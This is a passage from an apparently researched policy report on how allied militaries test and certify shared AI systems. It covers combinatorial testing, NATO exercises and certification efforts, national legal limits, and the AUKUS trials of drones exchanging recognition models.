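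If most failures come from one part or from two parts that don't work together, the partners can run far fewer tests than testing every combination would require. The nine tests below include every possible pair of choices, such as a British model on an American drone, exactly once.

| Test | Dataset | Algorithm | Starting model | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Australia | Australia | Australia | Australia |
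| 2 | Australia | Britain | Britain | United States |
| 3 | Australia | United States | United States | Britain |
| 4 | Britain | Australia | Britain | Britain |
| 5 | Britain | Britain | United States | Australia |
| 6 | Britain | United States | Australia | United States |
| 7 | United States | Australia | United States | United States |
| 8 | United States | Britain | Australia | Britain |
| 9 | United States | United States | Britain | Australia |

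At least nine tests are needed, because there are nine ways to pair a dataset with a drone and each test includes only one of them. The saving grows with the size of the problem. *Combinatorial Testing for Software Used in Metrology* (Kacker, Kuhn and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with nine factors and 172,800 combinations, in which 29 tests cover every pair.

The nine tests can miss a failure that needs three particular choices at once. Suppose the Australian dataset shows only large mines, the American model shrinks each picture before processing it, and the American drone flies high, so that mines look small. Any two of these might do little harm, but all three together make the model miss small mines. Test 2 combines the Australian dataset with the American drone, test 3 combines it with the American model, and test 7 uses that model on that drone. All three tests pass, and the partners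 never try the combination that fails. The nine tests cover only 36 of the 108 possible sets of three choices. Covering all 108 takes 27 tests.

How much this matters depends on how often failures need three factors. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the American standards agency NIST, reports that one or two factors cause most software failures, but warns that testing pairs is not enough. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that in one web server, a single factor caused about 40 per cent of failures and two factors another 30 per cent, while three or fewer accounted for almost 90 per cent in all. If the navies' failures followed the same pattern, the nine tests would include the cause of roughly three-quarters of them, and the 27 tests about nine-tenths.

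AI models may follow a worse pattern than web servers. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that this kind of testing assumes that few factors trigger most failures. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested models that answer questions about photographs. They altered the photographs, for example by blurring them, and the questions, for example by adding typing errors, applying each type of change at four strengths. Two Qwen models answered some questions correctly under all 40 single changes, but got 26 to 29 per cent of those questions wrong under at least one of the 400 combinations of a photograph change and a question change.

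These failures were hard to find because fewer than 0.6 per cent of the individual combined tests failed. Sets of 25 tests that covered every pair of factors found only 53 to 57 per cent of the affected questions. Wan and Wang found about 80 per cent with the same number of tests by starting with the combinations that had made other models fail. Allies could do this too if they keep a shared record of such combinations. The study used everyday photographs and small models, so its percentages may not apply to sonar.

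Each of the nine tests is also a full trial, so the partners need 531 mine encounters if they run the 59-mine test each time. They would probably also reject a good system, because a model that finds 99 per cent of mines has a 55 per cent chance of finding all 59 in one trial but only about a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so in all nine. The partners would do better to run larger trials that allow a few misses.

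If two software versions of every part are in service, each part has six options instead of three, and the number of combinations rises from 3⁴ (81) to 6⁴ (1,296).

| Versions of each part in service | Combinations | Fewest tests that cover every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 9 |
| 2 | 1,296 | 37 |
| 3 | 6,561 | 81 |

Withdrawing old versions therefore saves a great deal of testing. The partners also don't have to repeat every test after each update. If only the American starting model changes, they can repeat just tests 3, 5 and 7.

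### When national rules differ

A shared system can work perfectly and still recommend an action that the law forbids one partner to take. Australia, Britain and the Netherlands have joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions, and the United States has not. The treaty lets its members fight alongside states that use these weapons, but a member may not expressly request them when it alone controls the choice of munitions. If a shared planning tool recommended a strike with cluster munitions, an American officer might be able to approve it when a British officer could not.

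Governments also attach restrictions, known as national caveats, to forces they lend to a coalition. A caveat might limit where troops can go, or allow them to fire only in self-defence. Stanley-Lockman warned that allies who build decision tools on different legal and policy assumptions may field systems their partners cannot use. Each state must also do its own legal review of new weapons.

The partners could program the strictest state's rules into the system for everyone. This is simple to test, but it removes options that the other states consider lawful and may need. They could instead load each state's rules separately, so that the tool offers a British officer only what Britain permits. The rules then become a fifth part that can come from any of three states, which raises the number of combinations from 81 to 243, though 11 tests cover every pair. Since breaking a rule on the use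 of force could be a crime, the partners should test the software that blocks forbidden actions much more thoroughly than pair by pair.

Separate rules still leave a problem when one state's system passes information to another's. A drone from a state with strict rules might find a target that its own forces are not allowed to attack, and the shared network might send the position to a partner whose forces are. The first state could label the data to limit its use, but the partner's software has to recognise the label and apply the limit. A joint trial can test this by sending a restricted target's position through the network and checking whether the target appears in any state's strike plan.

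Coalition membership can also change during an operation. Richard and colleagues point out that when a new country's system joins a shared network of agents, national authorities may have no say in who exchanges information with whom, and each government may find it harder to tell which actions it is responsible for. A new member should therefore trigger new tests of permissions and stop orders, even if its software uses all the right data formats.

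### What NATO's exercises test

NATO already tests connections between national systems on a large scale. Its main event is the Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise (CWIX), held every June in Bydgoszcz, Poland. Engineers connect their countries' command systems to a temporary network, try to exchange data, fix what fails and try again. In 2025, nearly 3,000 people ran more than 25,000 tests on over 570 systems and other capabilities, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *CWIX25 Delivers Digital Interoperability for NATO & Nations* (2025).

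The 2026 exercise was larger, although the official figures differ. NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026), which runs it, counted more than 4,000 participants from 46 countries and over 30,000 tests. NCIA (2026), NATO's communications agency, reported more than 25,000 tests, and Polskie Radio's *NATO's largest interoperability exercise wraps up in Poland with 40,000 system tests* (2026) reported more than 40,000. None of them published a pass rate, which would be more useful than the total. The organisers acknowledged that some integration problems appeared only when engineers connected systems from dozens of countries.

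Many of the tests check systems against the common specifications of Federated Mission Networking, an initiative in which NATO, its members and outside partners agree on shared requirements, technical standards and procedures (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2023). The initiative aims to let forces connect at the start of an operation instead of building a new network each time. NATO's digital strategy (2026) requires forces assigned to its supreme commander in Europe to meet the specifications on a set timetable.

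The specifications come out in numbered versions called spirals, and several can be in use at once. An American official told AFCEA, a military communications association, that operations related to Ukraine had started with Spiral 2 or 3. At the 2026 exercise, a NATO corps headquarters in Greece tested its systems against Spiral 5 (NRDC-GR, 2026). A country that upgrades early may therefore still have to test its connections with partners on older versions. Allied Command Transformation is developing a tool called INSPECT to check software against NATO standards automatically, at any time of year. This would suit AI suppliers that release updates every few days and couldn't wait for the June exercise.

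The published accounts of CWIX describe tests of data standards, interfaces, software, command systems and operating procedures, but include far less about how AI behaves. At the 2025 exercise, participants demonstrated Maven Smart System NATO, an AI-enabled tool that combines information for commanders, but the organisers reported no error rates. An exercise like this could show that a mine-detection model's alarm reaches an ally's chart in the right place, but not that the object is a mine or that the ally's crew will understand the confidence score.

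Janes (2026) reported that NATO also tested Maven extensively during 2025 and in Steadfast Deterrence 2026, a headquarters exercise that ended in May. The testing included Maven's ability to write parts of an exercise script and generate an opposing force's responses. This tested the AI's output, but again no scores are public, and writing a realistic exercise is a different task from finding real targets.

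CWIX would be a good place to start testing AI behaviour, because the systems and their operators are already connected. The partners could send a set of pictures with known answers through the whole chain, from one country's model to another's planning tool, and count the errors at each step. They could also plant a false contact and check whether repeated reports of it are mistaken for independent confirmation. Secrecy would limit which models the partners could bring, but they could try the method first on unclassified ones.

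### Has AI strained alliances?

In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin-Greenberg (2020) argued that AI would make it harder for allies to operate together and to reach decisions. Only some members would have AI, so the burden of fighting would fall unevenly. Secrecy and incompatible formats would keep allies from combining their data, and an enemy could corrupt shared data by attacking the member with the weakest security. Governments would have less time to agree, would trust AI to different degrees, and might quarrel over faked videos. Lin-Greenberg expected informal coalitions to suffer more than established alliances, and thought agreements and common standards could help.

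The divide between members with and without AI has narrowed in at least one place, because NATO bought Maven for its own command. The programme's director told SIGNAL Media that Maven now has full authorisation for exercises and missions. Staff officers from countries with little military AI of their own can therefore use the same tool as their American colleagues. But this doesn't give those countries' ships and brigades any AI, and it makes the headquarters depend on an American supplier. Lin-Greenberg compared the divide to the 1999 air war over Kosovo, when a few allies did most of the work because the others had few precision-guided bombs, a shortage that a shared headquarters tool would not have fixed.

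The prediction about data has held up well on the technical side. Six years later, NATO still needs tens of thousands of connection tests a year, and its digital strategy still calls for standard data labels. Ukraine's Avengers Labs is a partial counterexample on the political side. It suggests that governments will share access to sensitive data, even in wartime, if they don't have to hand the data over.

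There is less evidence about decision-making. Lin-Greenberg cited a 2018 survey in which 13 per cent of people in Japan, 25 per cent in the United States and 43 per cent in Turkey trusted AI. However, headquarters officers who have trained with a tool may judge it differently from the public. Public opinion could matter more through politics. In another survey that Lin-Greenberg cited, 72 per cent of Germans and 74 per cent of South Koreans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, so their governments might refuse to let an ally use such weapons from bases on their territory.

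The argument about time looks plausible but unproven. Richard and colleagues report that in June 2026 the United States launched Agent Network, whose AI agents will continuously scan military data and present commanders with options. If American officers get options within minutes while their partners still have to consult their capitals, the partners may have to agree in a hurry or be left out. There seems to be no public case yet of allies making a bad decision for this reason. The Patriot crew in 2003 had less than a minute to decide, with no modern AI involved, so a shortage of time does not by itself show that AI is to blame.

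The best-known faked video in war appeared in March 2022 and showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian troops to surrender. The fake was crude, Zelensky quickly published a video refuting it, and it did little damage. Allies could set a harder test in an exercise by using a more convincing fake of an allied commander who is out of contact, to see whether their staffs check an order before following it.

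## Common standards, test centres and recognition of approvals

After a joint trial, each partner has to decide how far to rely on the others' work instead of its own. Mutual recognition is an agreement by which one state accepts another's tests, certificates or approvals instead of repeating them. Allies have long recognised one another's factory inspections and have more recently begun to recognise one another's aircraft certificates. NATO started work on a common certification standard for AI in 2023, but that work has produced fewer results.

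### What a state can accept

Suppose Britain has tested the mine model and the Dutch navy wants to use it. The Dutch could rely on Britain in five ways, each giving up a little more of their own judgement than the last. They could accept Britain's test site and run their own trials there. They could accept the data from British trials and judge it themselves. They could accept the British method as well, which means letting Britain decide what to measure and what score counts as a pass. They could accept a British certificate without looking at the data. Or they could accept Britain's fielding decision and put the model on Dutch ships because it is already on British ones.

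| What the Dutch navy accepts | What it still does itself | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Test site | Plans the trials, runs them and judges the results | Pay-per-use test ranges |
| Data | Judges the results against its own criteria | Joint operational testing of the F-35 |
| Method | Checks that the method covers its own needs | NATO's common quality requirements for suppliers |
| Certificate | Decides whether, where and how to use the model | Recognition of military airworthiness |
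| Fielding decision | Commands its own crews | NATO's headquarters software |

The last row has few examples. Governments whose officers use the Maven system in NATO's command rely on NATO's approval of it. That arrangement covers only a headquarters, and no ally appears to put AI on its own ships or aircraft just because a partner has done so.

Most of the saving comes from the first three rows. In the cost model for four navies, sharing a test set, simulator and method cuts each navy's bill from 13 million to 6.75 million. A navy that also accepted a partner's certificate and skipped its own acceptance test and local trials would save at most another 3 million. But those tests provide the only evidence from its own waters and crews, so they are a poor place to save money.

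### Factory inspections

When Norway buys missiles from an Italian factory, it can use a NATO standardisation agreement, STANAG 4107, to ask the Italian government's inspectors to check that the factory is following the contract. Norway tells the inspectors which risks it is concerned about, such as a new supplier of rocket motors. They plan their checks around those risks, visit the factory and report back. The contract refers to common NATO quality requirements, which build on ISO 9001, the civilian standard for quality management.

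The inspectors check only that the factory makes what the contract describes. They don't judge whether the missile is any good or whether Norway should have bought it, and Norway can still reject the goods. A check this narrow is easy to delegate. Reciprocity also helps, because most of the larger allies both buy and sell weapons. American law, for instance, lets the Pentagon inspect for an ally without charge if the ally does the same in return.

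### Aircraft certificates

Recognition of airworthiness goes further because it covers the design of an aircraft as well as its manufacture. Since 2008 the European Defence Agency, an EU body that helps member states develop military equipment together, has hosted a forum of national military aviation authorities. The forum wrote common requirements modelled on Europe's civil aviation rules. These requirements bind a state only once it writes them into its own regulations.

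If the Spanish authority wants to rely on French aircraft certificates, the French authority answers a standard set of questions about its legal powers, staff, independence and procedures. The Spanish authority assesses the answers and issues a recognition that lists which activities it covers and under what conditions. It can then use French certificates as evidence without repeating the work behind them.

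A group of European states shares a fleet of tanker and transport aircraft based mainly at Eindhoven. The aircraft are on the Dutch military register, so the Dutch authority oversees their airworthiness for the whole group. Each government still decides how to use its flying hours.

### Whether AI has the same features

An aircraft's design stays fixed between approved modifications, and air behaves much the same over Spain as over France. If a certificate turns out to be wrong, an accident investigation will often reveal it. The authorities also have long experience and can copy mature civil rules.

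The mine model has few of these advantages. A supplier may update it in days, and its performance depends heavily on the seabed. A missed mine may go unnoticed for years if no ship passes over it. The US Department of Defense guidebook on testing AI warns that frequent changes of configuration undermine attempts to generalise from particular tests. This is a problem for a certificate that a model "finds mines", because it would have to generalise widely from the tests behind it.

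Certificates could work much better for questions that have the same answer in every country, such as whether the developer kept the test images out of the training set, whether a second person checked the labels, and whether the team repeated the old tests after each update. A British inspector can answer these for the Dutch navy about as well as a Dutch one could, and they resemble the questions that NATO's factory inspectors already ask. Allies should probably begin by recognising each other's certificates on these questions, while each navy continues to test detection in its own waters.

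Allies might also find mathematical proofs easy to share. The guidebook recommends complementing physical tests with formal methods, which use mathematics to show that software behaves as intended for every input within stated limits. A developer might prove, for example, that darkening a particular sonar picture by up to 5 per cent can't change the model's answer. The Dutch navy could check the proof on its own computer, without having to trust the British testers. But nobody can define mathematically what a half-buried mine looks like on gravel, so a proof can't replace the sea trials.

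### The certification standard due in 2023

NATO's 2021 AI strategy set out six Principles of Responsible Use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Some are easier to test than others. Testers know where to start with reliability, because NATO requires every AI application to have an explicit, well-defined use and to be tested and assured within that use throughout its life. Explainability is harder to test because the strategy requires applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and two navies could easily disagree about whether the same model meets that description.

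In October 2022, defence ministers endorsed a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to make the principles usable. Each member state nominates one person, who may come from government, academia, business or civil society. The board met in February 2023 to start work on a certification standard for responsible AI, which NATO (2023) said was due by the end of that year.

There is no public sign that the board finished the standard. Nguyen's *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, a NATO adviser's presentation from May 2024, listed the alliance's milestones on new technology without mentioning a completed standard. Two months later, the revised AI strategy described baseline recommendations for testing and certification as still to be developed. NATO's *Innovation and technology*, an official overview updated on 30 November 2026, has a detailed timeline that records the start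 of work on the standard but no completion. The German Marshall Fund (2026), an American think tank, wrote in July that the United States and its allies had yet to adopt a foundational standard for military AI. NATO may have an unpublished version, but suppliers without access can't build to it, and allies outside the drafting group can't judge it.

The board's founding document, published by NATO, describes the planned standard as a process standard. It would cover how a team develops and checks its AI, but would not set the detection rate that a mine-detection model must reach. NATO's own bodies would have to comply once the board issued it, while member states could choose whether to use it. Even this limited standard would have helped with recognition, because the common quality requirements for factories are also largely about process, and they allow an Italian inspector to work for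 Norway.

The standard had a second purpose. *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2026), a study based partly on interviews with senior officials, found that NATO wanted its principles to persuade technology companies that it was an ethical and trustworthy customer. A short statement of values might be enough to reassure a company, but a navy needs much more detail to decide whether to skip a test.

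### Test centres and ranges

The revised strategy of July 2024 also called for an "Alliance-wide" landscape for testing AI. NATO planned to use test centres affiliated with the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), which runs competitions for start-ups and helps the winners develop their products. DIANA had expanded its network that March from 90 test centres to 182, in 28 countries.

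The network makes it easier for a start-up to find a laboratory, but the figure includes centres for every kind of technology DIANA supports, not only AI. Affiliation doesn't oblige any government to accept a centre's results. On the scale of recognition, DIANA is at the level of offering test sites. According to the strategy, NATO needed a better understanding of which testers, safety bodies and certifiers existed, which suggests that alliance-wide testing and certification were at an early stage.

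NATO's next attempt involved fewer sites. In June 2025 Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden signed a letter of intent to create a network of Innovation Ranges, permanent sites where companies can test new products in realistic conditions. Finland's range, which covers communications, held the first event in December 2025. Latvia's range, which covers uncrewed systems, began its first test campaign in March 2026 with 17 companies, four of them Ukrainian. NATO still described the ranges as a pilot in July 2026.

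The six ranges are trying to make their results comparable, which DIANA's larger network doesn't guarantee. According to a NATO official cited in UK Defence Journal's *NATO races to build counter drone marketplace*, when one range tests a system, observers from another should take part and check that both use the same methods. For the tests, NATO took a European civilian standard for trying out counter-drone equipment and worked with Britain, Latvia and the Netherlands to adapt it to military needs.

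Latvia has since opened another facility, AlliedTechLabs, an international centre for developing and testing defence technology (Militarnyi, *Latvia Opens Military AI and 6G Communications Testing Center With U.S. Participation*, 2026). A new site relieves a shortage of places to test, but each government that uses it still has to decide what to do with the results.

### Badges that are not certificates

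The summit that launched the ranges also endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan. Its goal is for allies to get new technology into service within 24 months, including about 12 months for testing and integration. Under the plan, NATO will award Innovation Badges to products that have been through its ranges, DIANA's centres or military exercises. NATO's overview calls the badges "NATO standards of approval", which suggests a more formal certification than they are meant to be.

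The official who briefed reporters in Latvia in May 2026 said of the badge, "It's not a certification, but it's an assurance level by a trusted party." A badge would apply only to the configuration that the range tested, and a significant change would require another test. Governments were still negotiating what would count as a significant change and how often companies would have to return for testing.

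That threshold matters more for AI than for most equipment. If every retrained model needs a new test, a company that updates monthly will rarely be selling a version that has the badge. Latvia planned five campaigns in 2026, so a company that changed its model just after one would wait about two months for the next. If retraining counts as a minor update, however, the badge may cover a model that the range has never tested. The partners could let a range keep a secret set of test pictures, test each new version on them, and save live trials for larger changes.

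A badge will also be weak evidence of performance if it rests on only a few trials. Ruitenberg (2026), in *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses*, described demonstrations in May at which one interceptor drone hit its target on the first and third attempts and missed on the second. Two hits in three attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 9 to 99 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an interceptor succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time, testers would need 29 hits in a row. These were demonstrations for visitors, and the badge tests may be more thorough, but 29 intercepts of real targets take time and money.

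Another interceptor at the range, Origin Robotics' Blaze, uses radar to find a drone and computer vision to follow it, while a human operator decides whether to detonate the warhead. The range is a clearing of grass and sand about 2 kilometres across, surrounded by pine forest. A buyer in southern Italy would want to know how well the vision software works against other backgrounds and in other weather, and whether the buyer's own operators would make the same decisions as those at the range.

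NATO expected to award the first badges in September 2026. Its overview of 30 November mentions no award.

The action plan also encourages allies to speed up the "cross-recognition of certification standards", but it makes this voluntary and leaves implementation to them. A separate part would let participating allies buy a product that another ally's innovation agency has already selected in a competition, without holding their own. This would recognise the other ally's purchasing procedure, so a defence ministry could save months of paperwork and still run all its own tests.

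### The counter-drone marketplace

NATO's most concrete scheme is a marketplace, launched on 5 November 2026, where member states can buy counter-drone systems (NATO, 2026). It is part of Drone Edge, a plan to invest more than $40 billion in counter-drone equipment over five years. NATO's communications agency runs the marketplace, and NATO promises in its overview that the systems will be "NATO-tested, NATO-compatible and available for purchase".

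According to Cazalet's *Procurement in one day* (2026), it opened with 16 solutions from five companies. Each corresponds to one of four scenarios: protecting a small site such as a command post, an area up to 3 kilometres across, a 20-kilometre stretch of border, or a moving convoy up to 300 metres long travelling at up to 50 kilometres an hour. Scenarios like these are a sensible basis for recognition, because a Polish buyer can see whether a test resembles its own problem. They include less detail about the enemy's drones or the weather, which may affect an AI model more than the length of the convoy does.

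Cazalet noted that NATO did not identify the exact products. It has not published their scores either, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the tests were or which version of the software was tested. Allied governments may see more. All five companies' solutions had already been used in allied countries and Ukraine, which is useful evidence, though past success doesn't guarantee success against newer drones. Nexithon Technologies' *A 2024 Startup Took Six of NATO's Sixteen Counter-Drone Lots* (2026) reported that no state had placed an order by 27 November, only three weeks after the launch. The first orders will show whether buyers accept NATO's tests or repeat them.

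| Element | In place by the end of November 2026 | Still promised or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Six, agreed in 2021 | An agreed way to test AI against them |
| Certification standard | A board that started work in 2023 | A published standard |
| DIANA's centres | 182 affiliated centres in 28 countries | An alliance-wide landscape for testing AI |
| Innovation Ranges | Six states in a pilot, with test campaigns in Latvia | A common method that all six use |
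| Innovation Badges | A scheme and proposed rules | A first award, and a rule on software updates |
| Marketplace | 16 solutions from five companies | Published test results and orders |

### National and European rules

Without a NATO standard, allies work from their own rules, which overlap most in their principles. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles in 2020: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Britain's five, from 2022, are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. NATO's list includes all the main ideas from both in some form, so allies are unlikely to disagree sharply about whether a model is responsible.

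The rules differ more in how much they require. Britain's directive, JSP 936, binds defence projects and requires a British official to vouch for AI from abroad. The official can therefore use a foreign certificate as evidence but must still make the decision. The American guidebook of February 2025 is advice for test teams. It gives much more technical detail on matters such as preparing data and checking simulations, so it may be more useful to allies as a source of shared methods. Its first edition left fuller coverage of generative AI, which produces text, pictures or computer code, to later editions.

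The European Union's AI law excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sold the mine model to a wind-farm developer looking for old bombs on the seabed, the law would cover that use but not the navy's. The European Defence Agency (2025) has begun to address this gap with a white paper on trustworthy AI in defence, which covers regulation, standards and testing from the acquisition stage onwards. The white paper is not binding, but the agency hosts the airworthiness forum, so it has experience of turning voluntary common requirements into national rules.

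The 23 states in both NATO and the EU could end up with two overlapping sets of guidance. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* observes that NATO prioritises interoperability, while the EU wants control over critical technology and a resilient industry of its own. The paper proposes "responsibility by design" as a common baseline for both. The two organisations would still need to agree on specific tests, because developers could claim responsibility by design for almost any model. Without changing their policies, they might start with a shared form for reporting results that lists the model version, the test conditions and the number of separate targets.

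### The American case for speed

Many Europeans worry about the gap between Europe and the United States. ICDS (2026), a research centre in Estonia, argues that the second Trump administration "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's AI strategy because of competition with China. European governments had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would keep complying with the shared principles. If they were wrong, an American test report might omit things that a European buyer has promised to check.

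The administration argues that delay is also dangerous. According to the German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation*, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says American forces must "aggressively adopt" AI to stay ahead. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 says that moving too slowly is a greater risk than fielding imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI whose behaviour doesn't fully match what its users want. The strategy set up a board to remove obstacles, with power to waive requirements that the law doesn't impose, and aimed to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

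This argument has much merit. If an enemy lays a new mine, a navy that spends a year perfecting its model will have no useful model for that year, and sailors may die. Troops also discover faults that testers miss, so early use in low-risk settings can improve a system faster than more laboratory work. The argument is weaker for systems that can kill people by mistake or whose failures are hard to notice. A poor summary of a logistics report is easy to spot and correct, but a model that misses a mine gives the same result as it would for an empty seabed.

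The Action Plan also proposed a virtual proving ground, and automated tests that run overnight could allow speed without reducing testing. The Pentagon has kept its principles on paper. Breaking Defense reported in late 2024 that the department was building online guides to responsible AI and that versions for foreign allies were published or under way. A current toolkit on Tradewinds, the Pentagon's platform for buying AI, still includes a self-assessment in which teams check their projects against the department's ethical principles. However, the cuts to the independent test office leave fewer people to challenge the answers.

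American and European approaches differ less in practice than ICDS suggests when it contrasts American haste with a European focus on safe, transparent and accountable use. ICDS also wants European allies to deploy military AI faster. European leaders endorsed NATO's action plan, which calls for accepting more "acquisition and procedural risks", and the NATO official in Latvia described the United States as a very big supporter of the plan. The timetables still differ widely. While a NATO ally takes the planned 12 months to test and integrate a product, an American partner could replace a commercial model several times. By the time the ally accepted the American test results, they would apply to an obsolete version.

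A European buyer can protect itself with a contract that specifies the tests it needs and gives it access to the results for each update. This is more reliable than assuming that the supplier's government shares the buyer's principles, and it would still work if policy in Washington changed again. Small buyers may lack the bargaining power to insist on these terms, which is a reason to negotiate together.

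### Forums outside NATO

The United States started the AI Partnership for Defense in 2020 to bring together defence officials from friendly countries. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Israel and Singapore, which NATO's standards don't reach. Officials have used it to compare policies on responsible AI, data and testing. It doesn't appear to have published a common test standard or the results of a joint test, and it can't require one member to accept another's work.

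The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are larger and more public. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023, South Korea the second in 2024 and Spain the third in February 2026. Their declarations support rigorous testing but are not binding and set no thresholds. About 60 states endorsed the Seoul declaration. In Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not. The expert sessions may have been more useful to testers than the declarations. For instance, the Seoul session on testing crews together with models produced practical advice that a navy could follow without any agreement among governments.

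### Why the last step stays national

Even allies with identical test methods would have to make some decisions separately. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each member state to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty applies to states that buy a weapon as well as those that develop it. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

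A model that only marks possible mines on a chart might need little or no legal review. If software used those marks to send an explosive charge without human approval, lawyers would want to know how often the model mistakes a diver or a civilian cable for a mine. They could use error rates from a partner's trials, but they would still have to apply their own state's law. Allies have accepted different treaties on cluster munitions and some other weapons. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have recently left the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines, while Norway remains in it.

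States rarely publish their legal reviews, so an ally usually can't read a partner's reasoning. Lawyers also can't review a new version of a system every few days. They could instead approve limits on its behaviour in advance, such as a limited area, a list of permitted targets and a maximum rate of false alarms, and review the system again only if tests show that it has exceeded them. Partners could share those tests even if each set its own limits.

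Governments also differ over when software may act without a person's approval. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, argues that NATO has largely solved how to connect autonomous systems, but not whose threshold for lethal action applies when two allies share a system. Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the allies field the system together. This would make the disagreement visible and testable, but it would not settle which government answers for a mistake.

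NATO's Status of Forces Agreement of 1951 partly settles who pays when one ally's forces cause damage in another ally's territory. If British troops on duty in Latvia fire an interceptor in peacetime and it damages a farmhouse, Latvia handles the farmer's claim. If Britain alone is responsible, it pays 75 per cent of the compensation and Latvia pays 25 per cent. If several states are responsible, they generally share the cost equally. The formula has no separate share for a country that tested the interceptor and reported it safe, so Britain would probably pay the same whether it had run its own tests or relied on Dutch ones.

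Britain therefore has a strong reason to check the Dutch results, and the Dutch testers have little financial reason to think about British troops. The two governments could agree that a tester pays part of the bill if its report was careless. But a country facing that bill might stop sharing its reports, and most allies would probably rather have the reports and do the last check themselves.

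## The AUKUS trials of shared AI models

Since April 2023, Australia, Britain and the United States have trained target-recognition models together, run them on one another's drones and retrained them during exercises. This has given them more opportunity than most allies to learn how far one country can rely on another's tests of AI. The three governments have publicised the trials but released few results, so it is much easier to find out what they tried than how well it worked.

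### The older research network

Defence scientists in the three countries worked together long before AUKUS. The Technical Cooperation Program grew out of a 1957 agreement between Dwight Eisenhower and Harold Macmillan to pool American and British defence research. Canada joined almost at once, Australia in 1965 and New Zealand in 1969, so the program's members are the Five Eyes countries. Its panels of government scientists exchange reports, compare methods and run joint trials, and each country generally pays for its own part.

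In November 2018 the programme tested command software at Jervis Bay, on Australia's east coast. The software combined American, Australian, British and Canadian components to direct uncrewed vehicles. AUKUS later used the same bay for maritime trials. Scientists can share a lot through a network like this, but they can't put anything into service. AUKUS added ministers who want equipment for their forces, and an export exemption that covers part of the trade between the three countries.

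It also left out Canada and New Zealand. The UK government's *UK, US and Canada to collaborate on cybersecurity and AI research* describes a separate agreement for Canada to develop and test military AI with Britain and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

### Upavon, April 2023

The first AUKUS trial of shared AI took place at Upavon, an airfield on the edge of Salisbury Plain in southern England. Officials from all three countries watched it on 28 April 2023. Dstl, the British defence laboratory, organised the trial, and more than 70 people took part. Britain supplied Blue Bear Ghost drones and Australia supplied CT220 drones from Boeing and Insitu. The UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023) lists three American research organisations among the participants, but the aircraft it names are all British or Australian.

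The drones flew as a networked group and had to detect and track military vehicles, including a Challenger 2 tank, a Warrior armoured vehicle, a hired self-propelled gun and an OT-90, a Czechoslovak troop carrier derived from a Soviet design. The teams developed joint models, tested them and flew them on different countries' drones. They then added new targets to the models and shared the updated versions.

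The Australian Department of Defence (2023) reported two world firsts: retraining models in flight and exchanging models between the partners' aircraft. It said the retraining happened "at the edge", which means on computers near where the models are used instead of in a distant data centre. Those computers could be on the drone or in a tent beside the runway. Their location affects testing, because a team on the ground can check a new model before sending it up, whereas a drone that retrained itself would need automatic checks.

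The exchange showed that one country's drone could load and run another country's model. It is harder to show that the model recognises targets equally well through a different camera. Suppose a model finds 95 per cent of vehicles from an Australian drone and 85 per cent from a British one. Testers would need roughly 140 independent passes by each drone to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. The governments did not report how many passes the drones made. The War Zone's *Drone Swarms Got Targeting System Updates In Flight In Recent AUKUS Demo* noted at the time that details of the trial's parameters and scenarios were limited.

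### South Australia, late 2023

The second trial tested whether robotic ground vehicles could finish their missions and stay connected to the network while under attack. Britain and the United States sent unarmed vehicles to South Australia, where they stood in for missile launchers and other uncrewed vehicles on long-range strike missions. Australian scientists attacked them with electronic warfare, lasers and interference with navigation and timing, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024).

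This is a good design for a shared test because the vehicles belonged to other countries, so the Australian scientists had less reason than the owners to go easy on them. The trial tested the AI in the vehicles' software, but the announcement doesn't describe any exchange of models or give the number of missions the vehicles completed or abandoned. Kimberly Sablon, then the Pentagon's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, said the partners had attacked their own systems rigorously to find and reduce weaknesses. They presumably found some, and a list of them would help another ally more than the news that the trial succeeded.

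### Project Convergence, 2024

The partners used shared recognition models again at Project Convergence, a large US Army experiment held in California in early 2024, this time as part of a simulated attack. Software added to a military map application helped a British RedKite drone locate opposing forces, adjusting as data came in. Another drone took detailed pictures to confirm what it had found. The information went to an operations centre, where a uniformed "AI officer" reviewed it before an Australian XT-8 drone carried out a simulated strike. Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems* reported these steps, but not how often the officer rejected a target or how often those rejections were correct.

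Several drones from each country shared the airspace while a joint team retrained models and loaded them onto the aircraft, according to the UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) said the core team working on the models was on the ground, which suggests that the drones did not retrain their own models in this trial.

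Sablon argued that the coalition was stronger because its models no longer trained only on American operational data. This is plausible, since a model trained on images from more kinds of terrain and camera should perform better on unfamiliar ones. The partners could test this by training one model on American data and another on data from all three countries, then comparing them on images that each country had kept out of training. They have not announced results from any such comparison.

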